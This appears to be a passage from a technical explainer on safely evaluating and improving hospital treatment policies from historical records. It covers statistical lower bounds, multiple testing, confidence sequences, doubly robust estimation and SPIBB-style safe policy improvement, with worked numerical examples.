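The floor is also uncertain, because it depends on survival under present practice, which the hospital has estimated with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues treat an estimate of the existing policy's value as if it were exact. The hospital can avoid this by computing a lower bound on the difference in survival, new policy minus present practice, and checking that the bound is above −0.01.

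### Testing several candidates

The error rate δ applies to a single test. If the hospital tests two candidates and approves whichever passes, it errs when either passes wrongly, so the error rate can be as high as 2δ. With δ = 0.05 and 20 independent tests of policies that are all slightly worse than allowed, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An algorithm that searches and tests on the same records has in effect tested every policy it considered, which may be thousands. Splitting the records prevents this, because the algorithm chooses the candidate without using the test set.

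A hospital that wants to test several candidates can divide δ among them. With 20 candidates, each must pass at an error rate of 0.25%, and keeping the same power takes about 2.2 times as many records. The AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis, was chosen from 500 models, and for that many candidates the factor is 3.4. These factors assume a normal approximation, which is less reliable at such small error rates. But Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, proves that the number of records needed to find the best of m policies grows only with the logarithm of m. It also grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best policy and the runner-up, and this gap usually matters more than m.

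If the candidates have a natural order, the hospital can test each at the full 5%. It might list policies that treat 10%, 15%, 20% and so on, test them in that order, stop at the first failure and adopt the last one that passed. It can approve an unsafe policy only if the first unsafe policy on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The hospital must fix the order before it looks at the test data. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses this method to select training data for simulated robots. Its certificate covers the share of unsafe examples in the data, not the policy that a robot learns from them. With 200 labelled examples per task, the procedure certified a selection on four of 15 tasks.

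Haroon and Fleming point out that the difference between δ and the chance that an approved policy is bad matters most when approvals are rare. Suppose a hospital tests 100 proposals, of which 80 are slightly worse than allowed and 20 are harmless. About four of the 80 will pass. If each harmless proposal has a 14% chance of passing, as the proposal to treat everyone does with 10,000 records, about three of the 20 will pass, and more than half of the approvals will be mistakes. If that chance were 80%, 16 harmless proposals would pass, and one approval in five would be a mistake. An approval from a small test set therefore deserves less trust than one from a large set, even with the same δ.

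### Comparing the bounds

Suppose the hospital has chosen its candidate using other data and can test it on all 10,000 records. If the candidate is to treat everyone, each patient's weighted outcome is 20 if the patient received the drug and survived, and zero otherwise. If the drug does nothing, the average is about 0.80. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the true value using only the number of records and the largest possible weighted outcome b:

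$$V \ge \hat V - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With b = 20, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the hospital must subtract 0.245 from its estimate, which leaves a lower bound of 0.555. A normal approximation instead uses the observed variance. The weighted outcomes have a standard deviation of 3.92, so the standard error is 0.039. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors, or 0.064, leaves a lower bound of 0.736.

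An *empirical Bernstein* bound lies between the two. Like Hoeffding's inequality, it is valid for any number of records and any distribution of outcomes within the known range. But it uses the observed variance, and the largest outcome appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes the same general pattern, in which Hoeffding-type bounds depend on the largest weight and Bernstein-type bounds on the mean squared weight.

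The table gives the amount to subtract from an estimate based on 10,000 records. The last two columns use the centred estimate of the difference between the policies.

| Bound | What it assumes | Survival if all get the drug | Change in survival if all get it | Change in survival if 10% get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Independent patients and a known range | 0.245 | 0.233 | 0.0122 |
| Empirical Bernstein | The same | 0.124 | 0.064 | 0.0034 |
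| Normal approximation | Independent patients and a roughly normal average | 0.064 | 0.029 | 0.0015 |

If the estimated change is zero, a policy passes when the amount subtracted is at most 0.01. The 10% policy fails with Hoeffding's inequality but passes with the empirical Bernstein bound, so the hospital can certify this small change without assuming normality. The proposal to treat everyone fails with all three methods. Reducing the amount subtracted to 0.01 for that proposal would take about 5.4 million records with Hoeffding's inequality, 256,000 with the empirical Bernstein bound and 82,000 with the normal approximation.

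The normal approximation is accurate in this simple example. If 400 of the 500 treated patients survived, an exact binomial calculation gives a lower bound of 0.768 for survival with the drug, and the normal approximation gives 0.771. Exact calculations like this aren't available when patients have many different weights.

#### Very large weights

With repeated decisions, the largest possible weight can be high enough to make the standard bounds useless. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues used 100,000 trajectories of 20 decisions each from the simulated-car task. The weighted outcomes averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but in theory one could reach about 2.5 billion. The value being estimated has to lie between 0 and 1, yet Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 and the empirical Bernstein bound gave −129,703.

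Their solution was to replace every weighted outcome above a threshold c with c itself. Since this can only lower the average, a lower bound on the new average is also a lower bound on the policy's value:

$$V \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(X_i, c) - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2 S_c^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here Xᵢ is a patient's weighted outcome, which must not be negative, and S²_c is the variance of the outcomes after the cut. If c is too large, the second term dominates, and if c is too small, the cut lowers the average too much. Thomas and colleagues choose c on a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. On the car task, the best c was around 100 and the lower bound was 0.154. This method would not help with the hospital's proposal to treat everyone, because every weighted outcome above zero is exactly 20.

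Even with the improved bound, proving that a new policy is better can take a great deal of data. In a marketing simulation built from a company's website records, users clicked an average of 0.0765 times under the existing policy and 0.086 times under the new one, a relative gain of 12%. Proving any improvement at 95% confidence took two million trajectories, which gave a lower bound of 0.077. With five million, the bound rose to 0.0803. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect this much data, but few hospitals could collect a similar amount.

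Researchers have since found other ways to limit the influence of large weights. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, weight each click only by the decisions made up to that point, which lowers the variance without adding bias. This doesn't help a hospital whose only outcome is survival at the end. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds even when the weighted outcomes have infinite variance, but the guarantee then improves more slowly as data accumulate. In one such case, the error shrinks with the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many records instead of four times as many. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that another method, logarithmic smoothing, gives bounds that are valid for choosing a policy as well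 as evaluating one, which might reduce the need to set records aside.

#### The t-test and the bootstrap

Thomas and colleagues call a method "safe" if its guarantee needs no false assumption beyond the basic model of the environment, and "semi-safe" if it relies on an extra assumption that is false but reasonable. Student's t-test is semi-safe because it assumes that the average is normally distributed. The *bootstrap* is also semi-safe. It treats the observed patients as if they were the whole population, draws 10,000 of them from the file with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this about 2,000 times. In the simplest version, the 100th lowest result is the 95% lower bound. Thomas and colleagues use a version that also corrects for skewed data.

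They compared the methods on simulated numbers with a long upper tail, like that of weighted outcomes. In 100,000 trials at each sample size, the truncated bound never exceeded the true average, so it was much more cautious than a 5% error rate requires. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% as they grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5% throughout, though Thomas found it was slightly above 5% in a longer version of this experiment in his thesis.

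The truncated bound is more cautious, so it needs much more data. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues ran the whole procedure on the grid, the car task and another marketing simulation, with δ at 0.05. On the car task, no change passed with the truncated bound at 50 trajectories. The first improvements passed at 900, or at 400 when the search was restricted to mixtures. With the bootstrap, an improvement could pass with as few as 50. With 5,000 trajectories, all three methods reached an optimal policy. No bad policy passed on the grid or in the marketing simulation, and on the car task fewer than 0.6% of approvals were wrong. These error rates may be low partly because the tasks left plenty of room for improvement, so few bad candidates would have reached the test.

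The t-test is conservative here because the rare large values are good outcomes, so a sample that misses them gives an estimate that is too low. If the rare values are deaths, missing them makes the estimate too high. If a drug kills 10% of patients in a small group and 20 of them received it, there is a 12% chance that all 20 survived. Both the t-test and the bootstrap would then give a lower bound of 100% survival, so either method would be wrong at least 12% of the time.

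A similar problem affects centred outcomes, where a death among treated patients becomes a large negative value. This hardly matters with about 100 deaths among 500 treated patients, but with five deaths among 26, the hospital should use an exact calculation.

### Replacing some of the weighting with a model

A hospital can reduce the variance further by predicting outcomes instead of reweighting them. *Fitted Q-evaluation* does this one decision at a time, starting from the last. It first fits a model that predicts survival from the patient's state and treatment at the final decision H. It then moves back one decision and predicts, from the state and treatment there, what the first model would say about the patient's next state if the proposed policy chose the treatment. For survival at the end of the trajectory, the rule is

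$$Q_k(s,a) = \text{E}\Big[\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_{k+1}(s', a') \,\Big|\, s, a\Big], \qquad Q_H(s,a) = \text{E}[r \mid s,a]$$

Here s and a are the state and treatment at decision k, s′ is the next state, and π is the proposed policy. After working back to the first decision, the hospital averages the predictions over its patients. Because this method doesn't multiply weights together, the variance need not grow exponentially with the number of decisions. With a single decision, the hospital fits a model of survival with and without the drug and averages its predictions under the proposed policy.

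The model also gives predictions where there are no data, and these can be dangerously wrong. In the earlier example, none of the 1,000 patients with kidney failure received the drug. Suppose it would raise their mortality from 20% to 60% but has no effect on other patients. If everyone got the drug, 76% would survive. A model that assumes the drug has the same effect in all patients predicts 80%, with a lower bound of about 77%. With 100,000 records of the same kind, the lower bound rises to just over 79% and the policy passes. More records narrow the interval, but it never accounts for error in the model's assumption.

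Simple importance weighting is more cautious here. Thomas and colleagues show that when coverage is missing and outcomes can't be negative, the weighted average is too low on average, so a valid lower bound on it also holds for the policy. In the kidney example, the weighted average is 72%, as if every patient with kidney failure would die if given the drug. The hospital loses this protection if it centres the outcomes or divides by the sum of the weights, because both methods then estimate no change in survival. It should therefore check coverage separately whenever it uses a more precise estimate.

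For a single decision, the doubly robust estimate, which uses weights only to correct a model's errors, is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat q(s_i,\pi) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the model's prediction for patient i under the proposed policy, and the second is the weighted error of its prediction for the treatment the patient received. Molitor explains that even a bad model causes no bias if the user knows the treatment probabilities, as when a website randomises its advertisements.

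When a hospital has to estimate the treatment probabilities, the bias depends on the product of their error and the model's. According to the economics survey, the method reaches the best possible precision in large samples if each error shrinks faster than n to the power −1/4 and each prediction comes from a model fitted to other patients. This result doesn't limit the bias in any particular file. Suppose the hospital evaluates treating everyone with a survival model that is wrong by ten percentage points, and its estimated treatment probabilities are wrong by 10% for the same patients. The bias can then reach 0.10 × 0.10, or one percentage point, which is the whole tolerated loss. The survey also notes that a correct parametric model can achieve even greater precision. An unusually narrow interval may therefore result from an assumption about the shape of the model, which the hospital would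 have to defend on medical grounds.

*Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) combines the bootstrap with a learned model of the environment and, separately, with a doubly robust estimate. On the car task and a task of steering around cliffs, both methods could give tighter bounds from less data than weighting alone, with error rates near or below 5% except when there were only a couple of trajectories. But neither method has a strict guarantee with finite data. When Hanna and colleagues gave the first method the wrong kind of model for the cliff task, its bound settled at the wrong value, and more data did not correct it. That bound was too low, which is safe, but a different mistake in the model could have made it too high. They also derived a limit on the model's bias, but it was too loose to subtract from the bound in practice.

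The doubly robust version avoids that permanent bias, but with few trajectories its estimate is pulled towards the value of the existing policy. Hanna and colleagues consider this harmless when the aim is to show that a new policy is better than the old one, because the estimate for a worse policy would be pulled up towards the old policy's value but not above it. This argument doesn't apply to a hospital that tolerates a small loss. If true survival is 0.80 under the existing policy and 0.75 under the proposed one, the estimate for the proposed policy could be above the floor of 0.79.

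Hanna and colleagues recommend the strict bounds when safety requires a guarantee and there is enough data, and the doubly robust bootstrap when the model's quality is in doubt. They add that a model may be the only option if nobody knows the policy that produced the records, as with doctors' decisions. Later researchers have often estimated that policy instead.

The choice of method can decide whether a policy passes. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, trained a sepsis policy on intensive-care records and computed bootstrap lower bounds in three ways during training. With importance weighting, the bound never showed that the policy was better than the clinicians' own. With a model of how patients' conditions change, the bound didn't show the policy improving at all, apparently because the model could not capture such complex data.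 With the doubly robust estimate, the policy passed. Since nobody knows the policy's true value, the experiment can't show which answer was right. A hospital should choose its method before looking at the test data, because computing several bounds and reporting the most favourable one creates the same problem as testing several candidates.

### When to stop collecting and switch

Hospitals continually produce new records, so a policy that fails today might pass next year. Abdelwahed and colleagues propose a loop for deciding when to switch. In each round, the system receives new trajectories, adds some to its training set, updates the policy and tests it on the rest. If the lower bound on the new policy's value exceeds the existing policy's value, the new policy takes over. On the car task, each round had 20 trajectories for training and 280 for testing. One learning algorithm produced a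 policy that passed in the fourth round, after 1,200 trajectories, when its value was estimated with either a model or a doubly robust method. With importance weighting, no policy passed in ten rounds, although some were in fact better than the existing one. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, mentions that the system producing the data acted at random 30% of the time. Clinicians seldom vary their decisions that much, so a hospital should expect to wait longer.

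Using new test records in each round keeps the policy from being tailored to them, but each round is another chance to approve a bad policy. If ten successive candidates are all slightly worse than allowed, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% level is 40%. To keep that chance below 5%, the hospital could test each candidate at the 0.5% level. In the sepsis study, Abdelwahed and colleagues had too few records for new test sets, so they used the same one every time, which they acknowledge causes a multiple-testing problem.

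The hospital might instead keep one candidate and check it again as records accumulate. This also raises the error rate, though by less, because each check reuses the earlier records. Two checks at equal intervals raise a 5% error rate to about 8%, and ten raise it to roughly 17%. If the hospital kept checking indefinitely, it would eventually approve a policy that is exactly at the limit. An ordinary 95% bound is valid when the number of records is chosen in advance, but if the hospital stops as soon as the bound looks good, that number depends on the results.

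A *confidence sequence* solves this by giving bounds that are all correct at once with probability 1 − δ, however many there are. The simplest kind divides δ among all possible looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, gives the nth observation an error rate of

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These rates add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. The user can therefore check after every observation and stop as soon as the bound passes, but this lowers the bound considerably when the weights are large. For the proposal to treat everyone, a one-sided Hoeffding bound on this schedule subtracts 0.66 from the estimate at 10,000 records, compared with 0.245 for a single look. If the hospital planned only ten looks and divided δ equally among them, the bound would subtract 0.33.

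Newer methods use the observed variance to subtract much less from the estimate when the hospital monitors results repeatedly. Molitor builds on one such bound, which remains valid however often the hospital looks. At 10,000 records, it subtracts about 0.18 for the proposal to treat everyone. That is less than Hoeffding's inequality subtracts for a single look and somewhat more than the 0.124 that an empirical Bernstein bound subtracts for one. In Molitor's simulations, stopping when the evidence was clear could use substantially fewer observations than a fixed sample size. The method assumes that the candidates are fixed at the start and, like other uses of historical data, that conditions don't change.

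Another approach uses a series of hypothetical bets to test whether survival under the proposed policy could be as low as some value v. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each new patient's weighted outcome being higher than v. If survival is no better than v, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the hospital can rule out v at the 5% level. The lower bound is the smallest value it can't yet rule out. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) derives bounds this way and proves a limit on their width that depends on the variance of the weighted outcomes.

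Once a new policy is in use, the records it produces make further changes easier to evaluate. On the car task, Thomas and colleagues compared a single improvement based on 200 trajectories with a series of improvements in which each approved policy helped to produce the next data. The single improvement reached an average performance of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the series reached between 0.7 and 0.86. The guarantee covers each step separately, so the chance of approving at least one bad policy grows with the number of steps. Thomas and colleagues also reused old test data in later steps to reduce the number of new records needed, which introduces a small bias because those data had already influenced which policies came next.

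Waiting for more data won't fill a gap in coverage. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) handles this by adding the largest plausible bias to each bound in a confidence sequence. In the kidney example, the hospital's doctors might assume that the drug's effect on mortality in patients with kidney failure is within 15 percentage points of its effect in everyone else. These patients make up a tenth of the total, so the bias in overall survival could be as large as 1.5 points, which alone exceeds the tolerated loss of one point. If the drug does nothing for the other patients, the proposal to treat everyone would never pass, and the hospital would do better to exclude patients with kidney failure.

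## Changing only the decisions that were observed often enough

A hospital can use a lower bound to evaluate any finished policy, whichever algorithm produced it. It can also be careful earlier, by letting the algorithm depart from current practice only where the records contain enough examples of the alternative. A widely used method of this kind is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), introduced by Laroche and colleagues. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the existing policy, not statistical resampling.

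### One patient state, step by step

SPIBB sorts patients into a finite number of states. In each state, it keeps the existing probability of any treatment observed fewer times than a threshold. It then gives the combined probability of the remaining treatments to the one with the best estimated outcome.

Suppose a hospital has 465 records of patients in one state, who received one of three treatments, and sets the threshold at 50:

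| Treatment | Records | Survivors | Existing share | Share if the best record wins | Share under SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 320 (80%) | 86.0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 60 | 51 (85%) | 12.9% | 0% | 98.9% |
| C | 5 | 5 (100%) | 1.1% | 100% | 1.1% |

An algorithm that picks the treatment with the best record would give everyone C, even though five survivors out of five are compatible with a true survival rate as low as 55%. If 750 states each had a treatment with five records and a true survival rate of 70%, about 126 of those treatments would have a perfect record by chance. SPIBB can't increase the use of any of these treatments.

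A threshold of 50 makes mistakes rarer, but it doesn't require B to be clearly better than A. The difference of five points has a standard error of about five points, yet SPIBB takes A away from 86% of the patients because of it. If B were truly five points worse than A, it would still look better about 20% of the time with these counts.

The drug example shows how little a threshold can restrict. If the hospital treats all 10,000 eligible patients as one state, it has 500 records with the drug and 9,500 without, both far above the threshold of 50. SPIBB would then propose giving the drug to everyone or to no one, depending on which group survived more often. If the drug does nothing, that choice is close to random. The threshold does protect patients with kidney failure if they form their own state. Clinicians never gave them the drug, so the count and the existing probability are both zero,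 and the new policy keeps that probability at zero. If the hospital groups these patients with others, the overall count of 500 passes the threshold even though none of those records come from patients with kidney failure.

When treatment involves several decisions, SPIBB models how patients' conditions change by estimating from the records how often each treatment in each state leads to each possible next state. It uses these frequencies to calculate the expected final outcome of every treatment, then reassigns the probabilities as above. Changing later decisions alters the expected outcome of earlier ones, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until the policy stops changing.

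Laroche and colleagues also tested a looser variant, which can lower the probability of a rarely seen treatment but never raise it. If only two of the five patients on C had survived, SPIBB would still give C to 1.1% of patients, but the variant would stop giving it. The variant often did better in their experiments, but their safety proof does not cover it.

### How many records the proof requires

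For SPIBB itself, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy is worse than the existing one by no more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \hat G$$

N is the threshold, |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of treatments, and V is the largest possible absolute value of the total outcome. The discount factor γ (gamma) is the weight of an outcome one decision from now relative to the same outcome now. It gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) decisions, or about 100 when γ = 0.99. Ĝ is the improvement that the fitted model predicts.

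Nobody knows Ĝ until the algorithm has run. To choose a threshold in advance, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, therefore set it to zero and solve for N:

$$N = \frac{32V^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

A model might have 750 patient states and 25 treatments, such as every combination of five doses of one drug and five doses of another. If the outcome is survival, so that V = 1, and γ = 0.99 and ζ = δ = 0.05, the fraction is 128 million and the natural logarithm is 533, which gives a threshold of about 68 billion. A treatment would have to occur about 68 billion times in a single state before the policy could change how often patients in that state receive it.

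The term 2^|S| contributes 520 of the 533. It is needed to limit the total error in the probabilities of the states the patient might enter next. That total depends on the largest error for any group of next states, and 750 states form 2⁷⁵⁰ groups.

Wienhöft and colleagues shrink this term by recasting each change of state as a series of yes-or-no questions. Does the patient move to state 1? If not, to state 2? Each question has only two answers, so 2^|S| becomes 2², or 4. The intermediate questions count as extra states, which raises the number of states to at most |S|²|A|, but that number appears only inside the logarithm:

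$$N = \frac{32V^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}$$

The questions exist only in the proof, so neither the algorithm nor the records change. The logarithm falls from 533 to 24.8 and the threshold falls to about 3.2 billion. Doubling the number of states to 1,500 would raise it only to 3.3 billion, whereas the older formula would go from 68 billion to 135 billion. Wienhöft and colleagues also derive a version based on the exact distribution of yes-or-no counts, which would bring the figure down to roughly 2.6 billion. (When Engelen and colleagues restate the improved formula, they print ζ where ζ² should stand, apparently by mistake. With ζ = 0.05, that would make the threshold 20 times too small.)

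These numbers are so large partly because the proof allows for every estimate being wrong by the greatest plausible amount in the harmful direction, whereas real errors partly cancel. Suppose B is truly five points better than A in half of the hospital's states and five points worse in the other half, with counts of 400 and 60 in each state. SPIBB would switch to B in about 84% of the states where B is better and about 20% of those where it is worse. Average survival would rise, but patients in the wrongly switched states would do worse than before.

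### Setting the threshold by hand

Wienhöft and colleagues call the required numbers infeasible in practice, and researchers who use SPIBB choose the threshold themselves, with published values from 3 to 1,000. The theorem gives a ζ for any threshold. With 750 states, 25 treatments and a threshold of 50, ζ is about 1,850 by the original formula and about 400 by the improved one, before subtracting the predicted improvement. The survival rate can't fall by more than 1, so neither bound rules out any possible loss.

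The method is still cautious, because it doesn't change a decision on the basis of five records. But a hospital that sets the threshold at 50 can't cite the proof for a tolerated loss of 0.05. It would have to test the SPIBB policy like any other candidate, by computing a lower bound from records that the algorithm did not use. For a single decision, the threshold makes that test somewhat easier, because the effective sample size in any state that SPIBB changes is at least as large as the threshold. In the state with 465 records, it is about 61. Over repeated decisions, the weights multiply and the threshold no longer guarantees this minimum.

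#### How it performs in simulation

In simulation, researchers can run the new policy and measure how well it performs. Laroche and colleagues used a five-by-five grid on which an agent must cross from one corner to the opposite one, and each move goes in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The existing policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each, and reported the average result for all runs and for the worst 1%. The second figure matters more to a hospital, which has only one set of records and can't know whether that set is an unlucky one.

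Ordinary learning, which treats every estimate as accurate, improved on the existing policy on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic one. This sometimes happened even with very large datasets, because the existing policy took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them. SPIBB's worst runs did not fall below the existing policy, apart from a slight loss with a low threshold and only ten trajectories. With a threshold of 20, it was safe and still came close to the best possible policy on large datasets. Even the improved formula requires a threshold of about 18 million to prove with 95% confidence that the loss on this grid is at most 0.1.

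Two rival methods did worse. One optimized for the worst environment compatible with the data. Its policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where observations were plentiful and uncertainty was lowest, instead of heading for the goal. The other subtracted a penalty for rarely observed actions. With the penalty set at 0.003, its average performance was excellent, but some runs on small datasets were catastrophic. At 0.002 or less it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 or more it also tended to stay put. Laroche and colleagues found the right setting by testing each policy in the simulator, which a hospital can't do. SPIBB's threshold must also be chosen, but setting it too high only makes the policy change less.

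The benefit of SPIBB depends on how good the existing policy is. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB in random environments with four actions in each state and existing policies that ranged from poor to nearly optimal. When the existing policy was poor and highly random, ordinary learning beat SPIBB on small datasets and was also safe, since almost any change was an improvement. When the existing policy was very good, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues count a modest loss as safe because the theorem allows one. Skilled clinicians with consistent habits are closer to the second case. They leave less room for improvement, and their records contain fewer examples of alternative treatments.

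More varied records also reduce the need for caution. When the grid data came from a policy that acted entirely at random, ordinary learning became safe with 100 trajectories. SPIBB still did better, although it was not completely safe with a threshold of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories.

Grids have few states, but measurements such as blood pressure vary continuously, so two patients almost never have exactly the same state. Laroche and colleagues therefore count similar cases in part. Each recorded case with the same action adds between 0 and 1 to the count, depending on how similar its state is. On a simulated helicopter task with 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, a standard neural network produced policies that were considerably worse on average than the existing one. The SPIBB version improved the average with thresholds of 1 or more and improved the worst 10% of runs with thresholds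 of 8 or more. But the count depends on how similarity is defined. A hospital that measures similarity only by age and blood pressure might count records of patients with healthy kidneys as evidence about patients with kidney failure.

Fifty hours of treatment from three patients provide less evidence than one hour from each of fifty patients, unless the recorded state captures everything relevant about a patient's condition. Hospitals seldom record that much, so it would be safer to apply the threshold to the number of different patients.

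### Getting by with fewer records

Wienhöft and colleagues tested their tighter formulas on two environments with 25 states and one with 376, running each experiment 1,000 times. They set a threshold by hand, calculated the ζ it implies under the original theorem, and found the lower thresholds that give the same ζ under the new formulas. On the grid, the policy began to improve with about half as much data. But that ζ was too large to be useful, so the practical effect was much the same as choosing a lower threshold.

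Other researchers reduce the need for data by adding knowledge about the problem. This can help far more, but the result is only as reliable as that knowledge.

#### Pooling treatments that work alike

Engelen and colleagues pool the counts of different state-treatment pairs that have the same probabilities for the next state. If treatment C works the same way in twelve states and has five records in each, the pooled count is 60, so C passes a threshold of 50 in all twelve. The hospital would need to know only that the probabilities are equal, not what they are. But they must be equal for every possible next state, which is a strong claim about patients who differ enough to belong to different states.

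They also remove any action whose best possible outcome is worse than the outcome another action guarantees, because such an action could never be best, whatever the unknown probabilities are. This requires knowing which changes of state are possible. It would probably remove few actions in medicine, where a very sick patient may recover or die under almost any treatment.

Engelen and colleagues ran these methods on five simulated tasks, with 1,024 datasets of each size and a threshold of 200. Pooling cut the amount of data needed by more than a factor of 100 on the grid and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions cut it by up to about the same factor on two other tasks, a taxi simulation and a version of Pac-Man.

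On three tasks, however, the worst runs performed worse than the existing policy, and pooling made the losses larger because one wrong estimate affected many states. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold to 1,000 reduced this problem and kept the savings. Engelen and colleagues point out that every loss was within the permitted ζ, but ζ was about 2,895 points in the taxi task and about 41 in a game of 20 rounds, so staying within it is weak evidence of safety.

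#### Ruling out treatments that might be dangerous

Galesloot and colleagues combine SPIBB with a shield that they calculate from the records. For each state and treatment, they put an interval around the probability of every possible next state. With N records, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

where δ_T is the overall error rate divided by the number of probabilities to estimate. They then work out the highest chance of reaching an unsafe state that is compatible with these intervals, and forbid any treatment for which it exceeds a chosen limit.

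In the state with three treatments, there are six probabilities, of survival and death under each. With an overall error rate of 10%, the highest plausible mortality is 28% for A, 35% for B and 69% for C. If the hospital sets the limit at 40%, the shield rules out C, even though all five patients who received it survived. SPIBB on its own would keep giving C to 1.1% of patients in this state, so the shield changes existing practice only because evidence is lacking. The improvement guarantee then compares the new policy with this altered version of existing practice. If clinicians had good reasons for giving C to a few patients, the new policy could be worse than what they actually do.

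The method assumes that the hospital can say which states are unsafe, which are the goal and which changes of state are possible. It also assumes that every state has at least one treatment within the limit. If a state has none, which might well happen with the sickest patients, Galesloot and colleagues allow the treatment that comes closest to the limit, along with others about as risky.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks, the largest with about 118,000 states, with 1,000 runs on each task and thresholds between 3 and 7. With small datasets, the shielded policies did better on average and generally did better in the worst 1% of runs. In the Pac-Man task, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average of all the unshielded runs at every dataset size. With large datasets, the two versions tended to perform alike. On an icy grid with holes, shielded policies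 trained on little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal, just as a medical policy of that kind would avoid dangerous treatments without curing patients.

#### Replacing the threshold with a budget

A fixed threshold treats 49 records and 50 records very differently. A softer version, Soft-SPIBB, gives each state a budget for change, and changes to uncertain treatments use up more of it. As *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* formulates the rule, the new policy π must satisfy

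$$\sum_{a} e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s) - \pi_b(a\mid s)\big| \le \epsilon$$

in every state s. Here π_b is the existing policy, e(s, a) is a bound on the estimation error for treatment a, and ε is the budget.

The budget can permit changes that the threshold forbids. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the error is 1 divided by the square root of the count. The error is then 0.05 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.45 for C. Based on the estimated survival rates, the best use of this budget is to move patients from A to C until it runs out. This raises the share on C from 1% to 21%, although the data on C come from five patients. A smaller budget would limit this increase, but it would also limit well-supported changes.

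*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* reports that Soft-SPIBB found better policies than SPIBB in earlier simulations and was about as reliable, although Soft-SPIBB's proven bound is looser. Wienhöft and colleagues add that Soft-SPIBB's guarantee depends on an assumption that rarely holds. In medicine, where trying a bad treatment even once can kill a patient, SPIBB's fixed threshold looks like the better default.

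### When nobody knows the existing policy

Since clinicians can't supply the probabilities that SPIBB copies, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* substitutes the observed shares, as the table of three treatments did with 86.0%, 12.9% and 1.1%. The proof still works but allows an additional loss of

$$\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\log(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

where R is the largest reward for a single decision, n is the number of trajectories, and δ′ sets the confidence in the estimated policy. The overall error rate rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. With 750 states, 25 treatments, R = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ′ = 0.05, getting this additional loss down to 0.05 would take about 450 billion trajectories. As with the threshold, the proof gives no usable guarantee at the size of a real hospital's records.

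Simulation results differ on how much performance SPIBB loses when it has to estimate the existing policy. It lost little in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, but its worst runs became clearly worse in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024). The second paper used a ten-by-ten grid on which the existing policy was perfect in most places but chose the worst action 90% of the time in a few. The different tasks may explain the disagreement, but a hospital cannot know in advance which of them its own records resemble.

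SPIBB depends most on the estimated shares in states with few patients, where the estimates are least reliable. If the file contains two patients in some state and both received A, the estimated policy always gives A in that state. If it contains none, the estimated policy gives every treatment with equal probability, which no clinician would do. Even with perfect estimates, following the SPIBB policy in the state with three treatments would require software to pick 1.1% of patients at random to receive C. Clinicians presumably had reasons for choosing which patients received C.

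### Deferring to the clinician

Clinicians will still be there when the new policy is used, so software can leave a decision to them instead of imitating them. Sharma and colleagues' method, Decision Points RL (reinforcement learning), does this. In each state, it considers only treatments that were observed often enough to reach the threshold and whose estimated outcome is at least as good as the average outcome of all patients in that state. It recommends the best of these treatments, or defers to the clinician if there are none.

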